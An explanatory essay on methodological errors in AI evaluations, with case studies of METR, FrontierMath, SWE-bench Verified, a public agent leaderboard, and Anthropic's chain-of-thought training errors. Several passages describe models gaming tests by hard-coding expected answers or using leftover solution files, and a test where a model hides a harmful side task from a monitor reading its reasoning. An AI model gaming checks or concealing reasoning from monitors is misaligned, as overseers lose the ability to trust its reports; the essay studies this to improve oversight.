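# How AI evaluation teams can learn from their own methodological errors

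## What counts as an error in an AI evaluation, and what it takes to learn from one

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the simplest form as giving the system an input and applying grading logic to its output. The result is usually a success rate. Papers report this rate, and leaderboards rank systems by it. Chen (2026) observes in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that decisions to deploy a system also increasingly rest on it.

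Evaluation teams, the groups inside or outside AI companies that test AI systems and report the results, make mistakes, as people do in any kind of measurement. Their field is also young. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance for evaluators, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Hospitals, testing laboratories and forensic services have spent much longer working out how to learn from their own errors. An evaluation team could borrow from them, but it first needs a clear idea of what counts as an error in an evaluation.

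### One run, from task to published number

Suppose a team wants to know how well a model can check a small firm's accounts. The example and its errors are invented.

The team begins by writing 100 tasks and an answer key. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a rule for success. In each of these, the model receives a ledger and has to find the one invoice that the firm paid twice and write its number to a file. While building ledger 31, somebody accidentally duplicates two invoices and lists only one of them in the key. A model that names the other invoice is right but gets no credit.

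Next comes the harness, the software that gives the model its task, tools and environment and records what it does. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, the harness runs each task four times, which makes 400 attempts. Each should start from a clean copy of the ledger. In this case the harness fails to delete the answer file between attempts, so the second attempt opens with the first one's answer already on the disk. (Anthropic met a relative of this fault in its own tests, where its model Claude read the version history that earlier attempts had left behind.)

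A team can test the wrong model, or a degraded version of the right one. For example, the company hosting the model may reduce how much text it can take in at once. The last pages of long ledgers then never reach the model, and the team reports a limit of the hosting service as a limit of the model. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that providers may serve degraded models and advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores.

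The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Ours expects "INV-0417" and rejects "0417".

Analysis turns 400 verdicts into a rate, say 60%, and a margin of error. If the analyst treats the attempts as 400 independent observations, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 5 percentage points. But four attempts at the same ledger tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the team would effectively have 100 independent observations and a margin of about 10 points. An analyst who uses the narrower margin may report a difference between two models that is only noise.

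Finally, the person writing the report copies in the figure from a trial run on 20 ledgers instead of the one from the full run. NAAIMES recommends tagging every log with the purpose of its run, which makes this mistake easier to catch.

### Why such errors stay silent

Each of these faults still produces a percentage between 0 and 100. If the wrong score is close to what the team expected, nothing prompts anyone to investigate it, as a surprising score might.

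Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed parts of two carefully maintained public leaderboards from their released records and found four faults. None had raised an error message or produced a value outside the range a reader would expect. For example, the harness stores a zero when an attempt never reaches the grader, and a failed attempt also scores zero, so the score doesn't show which happened. Liu argues that code reviewers would probably have approved each component, because each was reasonable and the faults came from interactions between components written by different people at different times.

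Chen points out that every run relies on the grader without testing it, because people treat the grader as the definition of success. To see whether bad graders could be caught, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in three test settings and ran eight checks against them. The checks caught 56 of the 63 planted cases and flagged nothing in the unaltered software. A team can therefore find most defects of this sort if it looks for them, but the checks never caught a grader that accepted numbers too far from the right answer.

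Silent errors can raise a system's score as easily as lower it. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe how their own harness, written in two programming languages, recorded every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between the two parts. Neither their automated tests nor inspection of the output revealed the error; they found it by going through the database. Outsiders seldom have the information to notice such errors. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI systems and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score.

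Anthropic addresses this with an internal rule that nobody takes a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation in detail and read some transcripts, the full records of what the model did. This helps with errors that are visible in a transcript, but it would not have helped with the margin of error above.

### Naming the error and its repair

A methodological error is a fault in how a team designed, ran, scored or analysed an evaluation, rather than a fault in the system under test. If the model picks the wrong invoice, that is a finding about the model, but if the answer key lists the wrong invoice, that is a methodological error. One attempt can contain both when a model cheats. NAAIMES mentions models that find solution files in the testing environment. The model's use of such a file is a finding, while the file's presence there is the team's error.

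Quality managers use the term nonconformity for work or a result that departs from the team's procedures or from an agreed requirement. Nonconformities and errors overlap but are not the same. If the team's rules require two people to check each answer key and only one did, there is a nonconformity even if the key is correct. If the rules prescribe a bad formula and the analyst follows it, there is an error but no nonconformity, so a team that looks only for departures from procedure will miss errors of this kind.

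A near miss is an error that someone caught before it affected a published result or anyone outside the team. It is worth recording because accidents and near misses have similar causes, and only the presence or absence of some defence determines which one happens, a point that Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) take from industrial safety in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*. A team can learn the same lesson from a wrong answer key caught just before publication as from one that was published.

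The most important distinction is between correction and corrective action. In 40 of the 400 attempts described earlier, the model wrote its answer, but the harness lost its connection to the grader and stored a zero. The team published a success rate of 54%, or 216 out of 400. When somebody noticed the error, the team graded the 40 saved answers, found that 24 were right, and changed the published figure to 60%. This was a correction because it repaired the faulty result itself.

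A month later the team tests another model, the connection drops again, and the zeros come back. The first repair could not have prevented this. Preventing it takes a corrective action, a change that removes the cause of an error so that it does not happen again. The term comes from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary. *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), treats "eliminate" as the key word in the standard's definition. Here the team would change the code to label an attempt without a grade "ungraded" instead of giving it a zero, and to stop the run with an alarm when more than, say, 2% of attempts carry that label. Connections will still drop, but they will no longer cause wrong scores that go unnoticed.

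A team needs both correction, which fixes the published result, and corrective action, which removes the cause. Liu notes that published numbers do not change when somebody fixes the code, so the old 54% stays in circulation until the team corrects it. Liu adds that after one component is repaired, the next release of another can still cause the same kind of error, and therefore recommends a check that covers the whole class, which is to print next to every score the share of attempts that reached the grader.

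An effectiveness check is a later test of whether a corrective action worked. In our example, someone would deliberately cut the connection in a dozen attempts and see whether the alarm goes off. Recurrence is a new error of a kind that the team had already recorded and supposedly fixed. How often errors recur depends on how broadly the team defines a kind. An error defined as "a missing grade counted as a failure" may turn up in three evaluations in a year, but almost nothing recurs if the definition covers only this connection in this harness.

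People under time pressure tend to fix a problem without addressing its cause. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, mostly ones with a reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 166 problems, such as missing linen or a missing medicine. In 93% of cases, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient, and in the other 7%, the nurse drew someone's attention to the cause. An evaluator who re-runs a crashed batch by hand the night before a deadline does much the same as most of these nurses, for equally good reasons. The figures cover obstacles, which nurses notice at once. Errors are harder to notice because, as Tucker and Edmondson remark, people are unaware of their own errors while making them.

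### Record, review, enforce

Any system for learning from errors must record them, review them and enforce the resulting changes. Recording means that someone notices an error and writes down what happened and which results it affected, in a running list or error register. In the review, people work out what made the error likely, how far its effects extend and what should change. Enforcement means making the change, ensuring that later work cannot bypass it, and running the effectiveness check.

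Drupsteen and colleagues divided the same process more finely, into 11 steps in four stages, and asked Dutch safety professionals how their organisations managed each step. They analysed answers from 303 respondents in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport.

| Stage | Task it belongs to | Respondents whose organisation has formal arrangements for it | Respondents who say it works well in practice | Running product of the practice figures |
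|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating and analysing | Record, and most of review | 85% | 65% | 65% |
| Planning the response | Rest of review | 70% | 60% | 39% |
| Intervening | Enforce | 59% | 51% | 20% |
| Evaluating | Enforce | 53% | 38% | 8% |

Drupsteen and colleagues conclude from the last column that organisations use less than 10% of their potential to learn. They calculated this figure by multiplying shares of opinion, rather than by tracing actual lessons through firms. The multiplication also treats the stages as independent, but an organisation that investigates well probably plans well too. If so, the true share could be anywhere up to 38%. The decline across the stages is better supported. Nearly every respondent (98%) had a formal procedure for reporting incidents, but barely half had one for evaluating what came of the reports. In three companies they visited, the researchers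 found no case in which anyone had checked whether an action prevented later incidents.

Current advice to evaluators has the same emphasis. NAAIMES recommends that they document the issues they find, decide whether to re-run the affected parts, and record any mitigation. This covers recording and correction well, but it doesn't address whether the mitigation removes the cause, or who would find that out.

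Three things in particular defeat such systems.

Blame is the obstacle to learning from errors that most people think of first. People who expect punishment or embarrassment for an honest mistake keep it to themselves or describe it too vaguely to be useful. As a result, the error register contains mostly harmless slips and leaves out the serious errors.

Ritualism means going through the steps of a quality practice while forgetting its purpose. For example, a team may hold its review meeting every month and close every entry on time, but keep publishing the same errors.

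Checklist decay is the loss of a checklist's effectiveness over time, as items go out of date or people tick them without doing the checks. Even an item that once caught a real fault can end up being ticked just to meet a deadline.

### How far the comparison with hospitals and laboratories holds

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from outside AI. The evidence on blame comes from hospital case conferences, the evidence on ritualism from accredited forensic laboratories, and the evidence on decay from operating theatres. It applies to AI evaluation teams only by analogy, and someone has to test whether the analogy holds.

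Unlike a surgical error, a wrong evaluation score seldom injures anyone directly; any harm comes later, through other people's decisions. This may make the error easier to admit, but it also means the evaluation team has nothing comparable to a surgical ward's count of deaths and complications that would reveal the error.

Evaluation teams also have fewer similar cases to compare. A hospital can introduce a checklist and compare thousands of similar operations before and after, whereas an evaluation team may run a dozen evaluations a year, no two alike. Suppose a certain kind of error spoils one evaluation in twenty, and the team's fix does nothing. There is still about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that the next ten evaluations will be free of it. Waiting to see whether an error comes back is therefore a poor way for a small team to check whether a fix worked, and deliberately planting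 the fault, as Chen did, is better.

Evaluation software also changes quickly, so a written procedure may be out of date before a team has learned to follow it. Gilda and Gilda revised the output format of their harness 13 times in five weeks, and Liu reports that the agent software, simulators and graders behind public leaderboards all get new versions within weeks. A lesson may also not carry over to the next piece of software. Chen's checks, for example, did not transfer to a second, independently built benchmark.

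Evaluators have one advantage over surgeons because they can keep a complete record of every attempt and grade it again. Liu found all four leaderboard faults in a few days from public files, without running any models.

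## Errors in published AI benchmarks and how they were corrected

In 2026, researchers reported errors in several benchmarks that people were already using to compare AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The evaluation group METR found an error in its statistics, the research group Epoch AI found errors in its problems and answers, and OpenAI found errors in the tests it used for grading. Liu, an outside researcher, found errors in the software behind two public leaderboards.

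### A penalty term in METR's time horizon

METR reports a "time horizon" for each AI model. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

To estimate it, METR gives a model about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results:

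p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Together, h and β also give the horizon for any other success rate, such as h(1/4)^(1/β) for 80%.

h and β are usually estimated by picking the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR (2026) explained on 20 March, in a note by Alexander Barry, that until 3 March its software had instead maximized 10 times the logarithm of that probability minus β². Subtracting a penalty such as β² is called regularization, and statisticians often do it to stop a model from fitting noise. But this penalty pulled β towards zero, where long tasks would be no harder than short ones, and Barry saw no good reason to pull it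 that way. It made the fitted curves flatter than the data warranted.

A flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon. The corrected fit for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on METR's list, is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. Those values give an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 71 minutes. If β drops to 0.5 and h stays the same, the 80% horizon drops to 45 minutes.

The effect on h depends on where a model's results lie. Suppose a strong model's results fix the curve at 80% success on one-hour tasks. Lowering β from 0.6 to 0.5 then raises the model's 50% horizon from about 10 hours to 16. For a weak model that passes 20% of ten-minute tasks, the same change lowers the 50% horizon from about 60 seconds to about 38. The real shifts were much smaller than in these hypothetical cases. METR's fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.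 Because the penalty tended to raise the figures for strong models and lower them for weak ones, it probably made progress look slightly faster than it was.

METR's Beth Barnes and David Rein discussed the mistake in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk. They explained that the penalty had little effect when METR had plenty of data to fit. By 2026 the best models passed most of the tasks, so there were few failures to constrain the curve, and the penalty affected it more. A code reviewer who judged the penalty harmless a year earlier would have been nearly right at the time.

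METR's error bars could not have revealed the problem either. METR calculates them by refitting the curve to random samples of its tasks, and every refit included the penalty. For any single model, the error was small compared with these bars, which extend about a factor of two in each direction for the most recent model. But error bars describe chance variation, and the penalty shifted the results of all the strongest models in the same direction.

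METR announced the correction in a thread on X and listed it in its *Progress Report* (2026) as a "modelling error correction". METR did not name the person who noticed the mistake or say when the term entered the code. If the term was there from the first publication in March 2025, the error went uncorrected for almost a year.

Barry worried that one clear mistake meant there might be others, and looked for them. Eleven alternative curves gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, much as the penalty did. METR had therefore removed one cause of overly flat curves, but another with a larger effect on this model remained.

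### Faulty problems in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch completed the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3 in February 2025 and the 50 of Tier 4, the hardest tier, that June.

Earlier estimates put the error rate in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark at 7% to 10%, according to *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, an article on the financial news site Value The Markets. On 11 May 2026, Epoch posted a notice on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors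 in 42% of the problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. It therefore removed 14% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, but less than 2% of those in the other tiers, perhaps because the hardest problems were also the hardest to repair.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores went up and rankings stayed broadly similar after the corrections. This makes sense if the errors had lowered most strong models' scores by about the same amount. When a third of the problems have fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician can count on only about 67%. That limit hardly matters while models solve a few percent of the problems, but it matters a great deal once they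 approach it. Because the rankings changed little, people who used FrontierMath to compare models were not badly misled, but the original scores understated the share of such problems that AI can solve.

Epoch has not explained why expert review missed so many errors, but the benchmark's design suggests some reasons. To check a problem properly, a reviewer has to solve it from scratch, which can take days. Reading the author's solution is quicker, but a reviewer who follows the author's reasoning can easily miss the same mistake. The model must also return one exact answer, so a small mistake anywhere in a long derivation invalidates the whole problem.

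Model results at the time didn't reveal the errors, because the models failed nearly every problem and a disagreement with the answer key looked like one more failure. Disagreements became a reason to check the key only once models were good at these problems. Few outsiders could help find the mistakes either, because Epoch keeps all but 12 of the problems private so that models don't memorise them from training data.

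The low estimate of the error rate probably had a similar origin. The final figure was 42%, so the check that produced the estimate of 7% to 10% found only about one faulty problem in five. If a second reader tends to miss the same errors as the first, an estimate based on the second reading will be too low.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model must fix a reported fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Software tests, mostly written to go with the original human fix, grade the model's fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 to repair an older one, SWE-bench, whose tests often rejected correct fixes. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

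By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In one, the tests look for a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In others, the tests check for features that the description doesn't require.

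The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not reliably solve. That is 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The share of flawed tasks among the other 362 is probably lower, since o3 could usually pass them. However, OpenAI started from o3's failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept a wrong fix.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 84% without prior knowledge of the tasks. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers) for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then probed models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks, which the models had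 evidently seen during training. The bad tests lowered scores and memorised solutions raised them, so nobody could tell from a score how large either effect was.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The benchmark had been in use for 18 months.

### Three faults behind one leaderboard

Liu's audit, published in November 2026, examined the harness, the software that runs and records tests, rather than the tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents (models that act through tools) on accuracy and cost. Its builders wanted to replace many inconsistent harnesses with a single careful one.

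One of HAL's benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, has an agent change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on it with two agent programs: Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose solution involves the booking database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are worse at specialised work.

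But the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without a reply from the simulated customer, so the conversation never formally ended. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap disappeared.

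The new figure is a fairer comparison, but it overstates what the Generalist can do. Most of the gain came from tasks where the agent only has to look something up. The benchmark passes any attempt at these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change to a booking, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%.

HAL's cost column had a different fault. The logging software recorded some calls to a model twice, once at an outer layer and once at an inner one, and HAL counted both. This exactly doubled the listed cost in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked but left 46 correct. Because the error was uneven, it also distorted cost comparisons between agents. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. HAL's team had already found these duplicates and removed them from the transcripts for its own analysis of the logs, but not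 from the cost column.

The records of what agents did also contained actions by the grader. The grader runs the reference solution in the same environment to work out the correct final state of the database, which adds the solution's steps to the agent's record. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed a complete correct solution. This did not affect any score, but someone who studied the records, or trained a model on them, would credit the agent with the grader's work.

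Liu reported the three faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them from its own archive. Liu's first audit also contained an error. It checked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, so it missed 73 attempts in which they appeared in the middle. Liu posted a correction in the same public discussion.

### Re-scoring old results

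After a team corrects a benchmark, new scores may not be comparable with those the team published before. How easily the team can update the old scores depends on what it changed.

METR's error was easy to correct because it was in the analysis. METR had saved every pass and failure, so it could refit the curve for all its models without rerunning any of them. Epoch's correction was harder because it changed the wording of some problems as well as the answers, and a model's saved answer to the old question can't be used to score it on the new one. Epoch published new scores for a selection of notable models and kept the first version of the benchmark available. Anyone who finds a FrontierMath score in an older paper now has to work out which version it refers to.

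Version numbers help with this, as long as they change whenever the scores do. METR released version 1.1 of its time horizon estimates in January 2026, with more tasks and a new harness. Its *Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)* page shows the original and version 1.1 estimates side by side and links to the code and raw data. But METR kept the 1.1 label when it corrected the estimates in March, so two people who both cite version 1.1 may give different horizons for the same model.

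OpenAI left the old SWE-bench Verified scores as they were. It could in principle have dropped the flawed tasks and recalculated everyone's scores, but this would not have dealt with the memorised solutions. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results for it on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Re-scoring can also go wrong. The benchmark τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, has a command that grades saved attempts again with newer software. Liu tried it on three groups of tasks:

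- **Banking.** The maintainers had announced their grading fixes, warned that old and new scores were not comparable, and published scores from before and after. The fixes still moved one model, Gemini 3 Flash, from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- **Airline.** The maintainers had changed the criteria for success in 14 of 50 tasks and listed the changes, but without such a warning. Grading four older files again changed the verdict on 77 of 800 attempts and moved models' scores by anything from −7 to +2.5 points.
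- **Telecom.** The software recognises one way of running the tests by the name of the agent. Four files used a slightly different name, so it rebuilt the test environment without some necessary tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual steps, but it carried on and returned a score.

The banking case shows that even a correct and well-announced fix can change a ranking. In the telecom case, a team that trusted the command would have replaced good scores with bad ones.

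### Correction or corrective action

All the organisations in these cases responded to the errors, but mostly by dealing with the faulty results. Corrective actions, which address the cause of an error so that it doesn't happen again, are harder to find.

| Benchmark | Who found the error | How long it stood | What happened to old results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR announced it; finder not named | Up to a year | METR recalculated them for all models |
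| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with AI assistance | About 15 months (Tiers 1–3) or a year (Tier 4) | Epoch re-scored selected models and kept version 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 18 months | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| HAL | Liu, an outsider | About 11 months from HAL's 2025 paper | HAL added notes and left the numbers unchanged |

METR made the penalty so weak that it has no practical effect. Barnes and Rein concluded that they should always graph the data. This is sensible, but people have to keep doing it, and a 20% shift is hard to see when the error bars span a factor of two. A stronger safeguard would be to generate artificial results from known values of h and β and check that the software recovers them, including for a model that passes nearly everything. That test would catch the penalty and many other faults in the fit.

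The changelog covers only the repairs, but Epoch's AI-assisted review could also become a corrective action if every new problem had to pass it before entering the benchmark.

The HAL team responded quickly and openly but did not fully correct the errors. As of 3 November, HAL's pages carried notes that some listed costs were too high and that the Generalist's airline scores were a lower bound, but the team had not recalculated the costs. It had archived HAL's code in July, which makes further changes less likely. The practice of mixing the grader's actions with the agent's comes from TAU-bench, whose maintainers had not answered Liu's report as of 3 November.

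Liu proposes four checks that would expose whole classes of such errors. A leaderboard would publish the share of attempts that reached the grader and the ratio of all logged usage to usage counted only once, where a value of exactly 2 indicates double counting. It would label each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. It would also list the versions of the grading software and task data behind every score, and anyone who re-graded old attempts would publish the differences. Liu also wants the re-grading software to stop when too many steps differ from the original run, which would have prevented the telecom collapse. These proposals would be corrective actions if a leaderboard adopted and enforced them. τ²-bench has independently taken a step in this direction by listing its version 2.0 results on a separate page from older ones.

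OpenAI withdrew its faulty benchmark and, in the same announcement, recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It had checked Pro for memorised solutions and found fewer than in the old benchmark, but it reported no audit of Pro's tests. When it later audited them, it found that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, The Decoder reported, and on 8 July 2026 it withdrew its recommendation. Leading models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Switching benchmarks had not removed a cause of the errors, because Pro's builders, like those of SWE-bench, had taken their tasks automatically from the history of real software projects, where descriptions are often vague and the tests fit one particular solution.

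## The same mistake more than once: exposed chains of thought at Anthropic

METR could recalculate its time horizons because it had kept sound records of what each model did. Some errors are harder to correct because they damage the evidence. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reported three times that it had trained Claude models in ways that might make their chains of thought less trustworthy. The last two reports concerned technical errors of the same kind.

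### Why developers keep the reasoning out of the reward

Evaluators read a model's chain of thought for clues about why it behaved a certain way, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also automatically monitors chains of thought during training and after release, as one of several layers of protection.

This evidence is useful only if training has not taught the model to tidy up its reasoning. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode, and its score is the reward. The task, its tools and its scoring code form an environment.

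Suppose a model has to repair a program but can't find the fault. It writes in its chain of thought that it will hard-code the answers the tests expect, and then does so. If the scoring code checks only whether the tests pass, the model gets the reward, but anyone who reads its reasoning can see that it cheated. If the scorer also reads the reasoning and marks the attempt down, training will favour attempts in which the model doesn't cheat, but also those in which it cheats without mentioning it. An evaluator who later finds nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning can't tell which behaviour it learned.

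Even without such pressure, a chain of thought is an incomplete record. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic expressed little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate. It claimed more narrowly that a model can do only limited step-by-step thinking without writing it down, so a complicated plan should leave traces in the text. Simple thoughts, such as noticing that a task is probably a test, need not leave any. Pressure on the reasoning is most likely to suppress these thoughts, because the model can omit them without doing worse at the task.

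### From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, and asked METR to review it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Opus 4 had never received a negative reward for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

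In the final version, Anthropic (2025) wrote that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against such training, so it was not a nonconformity, but Anthropic had still given its reviewers a wrong answer about its own model. Only METR's questions had revealed internal miscommunications about the issue. METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.

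Anthropic had by then changed its practice. Its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (October 2025), an account of the new model and its tests, stated that the company had not directly penalised unwanted content in the reasoning of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic disclosed the first technical error in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The reward had taken the chain of thought into account in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Most of these came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The share is small, but a scorer seems more likely to react to the reasoning in such a task than in a mathematics problem, for example.

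In a separate risk report on Opus 4.6 that month, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. On 7 April, it disclosed a second and much larger error. The scoring code had had access to the chain of thought in three kinds of environment, which covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. These environments made up about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the February statement about Opus 4.6 had been wrong. Anthropic gave no percentages for these two models.

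Exposing a chain of thought to a scorer creates training pressure on the reasoning only if the reasoning can affect the score. It won't affect the score from a program that just compares a spreadsheet with the correct one, but it may affect the score from a model that judges the overall quality of an attempt. Anthropic reported that the scorers included some preference models, which are trained to judge which of several responses is better. It did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

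In SHADE-Arena, evaluators tell a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic suggested that the cause might be the models' training on older models' reasoning or their habit of sometimes thinking in the visible answer. The larger exposure, which Anthropic had not yet reported, is a third possible cause, and the published figures don't show which of the three were responsible.

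Another test in the system card was even less likely to reveal the problem. Anthropic trained one copy of Opus 4.6 on the model's original reasoning about mathematics problems and another on paraphrases of that reasoning, and the two copies performed about equally well. This is good evidence that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. But a paraphrase also leaves out whatever the original left out, so the test could not show whether the model had learned to omit things from its reasoning.

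Anthropic also cannot repair the affected models by fixing the scoring code, because they have already learned from the faulty rewards. The effects may pass to later models, because Anthropic begins training new models partly on transcripts from older ones. It traces this chain back to earlier models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### Redwood Research's criticism

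Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). The paper argued that after the first technical error, Anthropic should have changed its development process so that the reasoning could not reach the scorer again.

Redwood was less worried about Mythos Preview than about later, more dangerous models. Developers plan to judge those models by measurements that training is not supposed to affect, and if they can't keep training from affecting one such measurement, their assurances about the others are less credible. Redwood expects the problem to grow as companies hand more of their development work to AI systems, which mostly try to do well on whatever someone might check and could easily miss a fault like this one.

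Redwood also qualified its criticism. It thanked Anthropic for its openness, without which outsiders could not have examined the errors. It noted that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought and that the company seemed to take more care over the central parts of its safety case. Redwood therefore didn't treat the errors as representative of Anthropic's safety work, and it doubted that they were the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models.

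The larger error had already affected Opus 4.6 by the time Anthropic published that model's system card, so it did not arise after Anthropic had dealt with the smaller one. In this respect Anthropic's review failed, because finding one leak did not lead the company to find the other. Searching for other leaks at that point might also have reduced the damage to Mythos Preview, whose reinforcement learning was under way in February.

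Anthropic had partly agreed with this criticism before it was made. Its *Alignment Risk Update* said that errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigor that would be "insufficient for more capable future models", although Anthropic did not think these errors made Mythos Preview significantly dangerous.

### How many checks it takes to find a leak

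Redwood estimated that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by inspecting exactly what the scorer received in 100 random episodes. If a fraction f of episodes has the fault, the chance that a random sample of n episodes includes none of them is (1 − f)^n. The larger error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of missing it in a sample of 100 was 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000.

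| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 random checks all miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (the larger error) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller error) | 99% | about 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises the fault every time. Redwood added that this requires someone to tell the inspector that the scorer is not supposed to see the reasoning. That was not a safe assumption at Anthropic, which had miscommunicated on this point. An inspector who overlooks half the cases would still have only about a 1.7% chance of missing the larger error in 100 checks.

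Random sampling is a poor way to find the smaller error, because no one is going to read the 30,000 episodes it would require by hand. Redwood suggested concentrating some checks on influential parts of training, such as the end. If all the faulty episodes fell in the last tenth of training, about 3,000 checks there would be enough. Checking by environment could take far fewer. A fault in an environment's scoring code probably affects every episode in that environment, so one check per environment would catch it.

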